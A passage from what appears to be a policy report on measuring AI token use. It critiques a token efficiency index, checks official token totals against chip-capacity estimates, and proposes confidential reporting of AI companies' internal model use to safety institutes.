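*The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) scores organizations from 0 to 100 on how efficiently they use tokens. It combines three ratios: the share of input that comes from the cache, the number of times the organization reuses each cached token (on a logarithmic scale), and the share of tokens from the most expensive third of models, with a lower share scoring higher. The index rescales each ratio so that the best organization gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

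The weights come from a method called benefit of the doubt. For each organization, a program finds the weights that give it the highest possible score:

score = maximum of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the organization's rescaled ratios. The weights can't be negative, and no organization may score above 1 with the same weights. An organization with the best cache ratio can therefore get a perfect score by putting all its weight on that ratio, however poorly it does on the other two. Seven of the 39 organizations had perfect scores with this method. To limit the influence of outliers, the final version compares each organization with 500 random groups of 15 peers and averages the results.

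The ranking depends heavily on the method. One organization was eighth with equal weights, 32nd with the standard version and eighth again with the final one. The final scores also barely distinguish most organizations, since 36 of the 39 are above 90.

More fundamentally, the index doesn't measure output, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge. An agent can improve its cache ratio by making more calls to complete the same task. In the earlier example of an agent that adds 2,000 tokens at each step, cached input makes up 85% of the total after 10 calls and 98% after 100. The index also counts all use of expensive models as wasteful, even when a cheap model would have failed. The data come from a public leaderboard that users of coding tools choose to join, and 20 of the 39 organizations consist of a single account. The index could help a company find savings, but a national agency shouldn't use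 it to judge whether AI use is productive.

### Checking totals against the world's chips

An agency can check reported totals against the number of tokens that existing chips could produce. Epoch AI estimated this number for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. It assumed that all of these chips ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model.

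To process a request, a chip has to do calculations and move data from memory. Because it can do both at once, the slower of the two sets the pace. Epoch AI calculated both times and adjusted the results to match 111 real test runs. For requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, a rack of 72 GB200 chips produces about 400,000 output tokens a second. The 27,000 racks sold would produce 10.8 billion, and the GB300 racks bring the total to about 20 billion. With longer inputs, capacity falls sharply:

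| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Capacity (output tokens per second) | China's June total at the same ratio | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 640 million | 3% |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 220 million | 4% |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 45 million | 9% |

The last two columns apply the estimate to China's official count of 500 trillion tokens a day, or 5.8 billion a second, assuming it includes both input and output. The count passes the test easily, but so would one several times as large. A stricter test would use only the chips in China and the models they run. Beijing's first "token factory" can produce 1.4 trillion tokens a day in its initial phase, according to 贾, so China's total is equivalent to about 360 such factories at full capacity.

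The check is more informative for growth. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to process tokens, for a fixed model and length of request, grows 3.4-fold a year. Google's token total grew 6.7-fold in the year to May 2026. If Google's capacity grew at the world's rate, it processed about twice as many tokens per unit of capacity as a year earlier. As with China's count, either greater efficiency or a broader count could explain this. An agency that saw such a gap in a provider's return could ask the provider which explanation was right.

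Chip estimates can also expose disagreements about how many tokens the world uses. Epoch AI cites a figure from the research firm Exponential View of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 13 quadrillion a month, which is roughly twice Borri and colleagues' estimate for May. Both figures are well within what the chips could produce for short requests, so we can't tell from capacity which is more accurate.

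### Use inside AI companies

An AI company's internal use of its own models doesn't appear in spending data or on marketplaces such as OpenRouter, because nobody is billed for it. This use can be large. By May 2026, Google's internal development tools were processing more than three trillion tokens a day. If a developer kept its strongest model only for its own research, market data would show no use of that model.

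Providers should report their own staff's use separately, divided into AI research and other work, and say how much of it involves unreleased models. They should also report how many research tasks agents completed and what share a person reviewed. Safety institutes have the strongest reason to want this information, because AI that helps build the next models could speed up progress before outsiders notice.

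The trade secret objection is strongest here, because a sudden rise could reveal a new research project to competitors. A company could report confidentially to the safety institute every quarter, and a year later the institute could publish a combined figure for several companies. Chip data would provide a rough check on these reports. If an agency knows how much computing capacity a company has and how much of it serves customers, the remainder is an upper limit on what the company can use for training and internal work.
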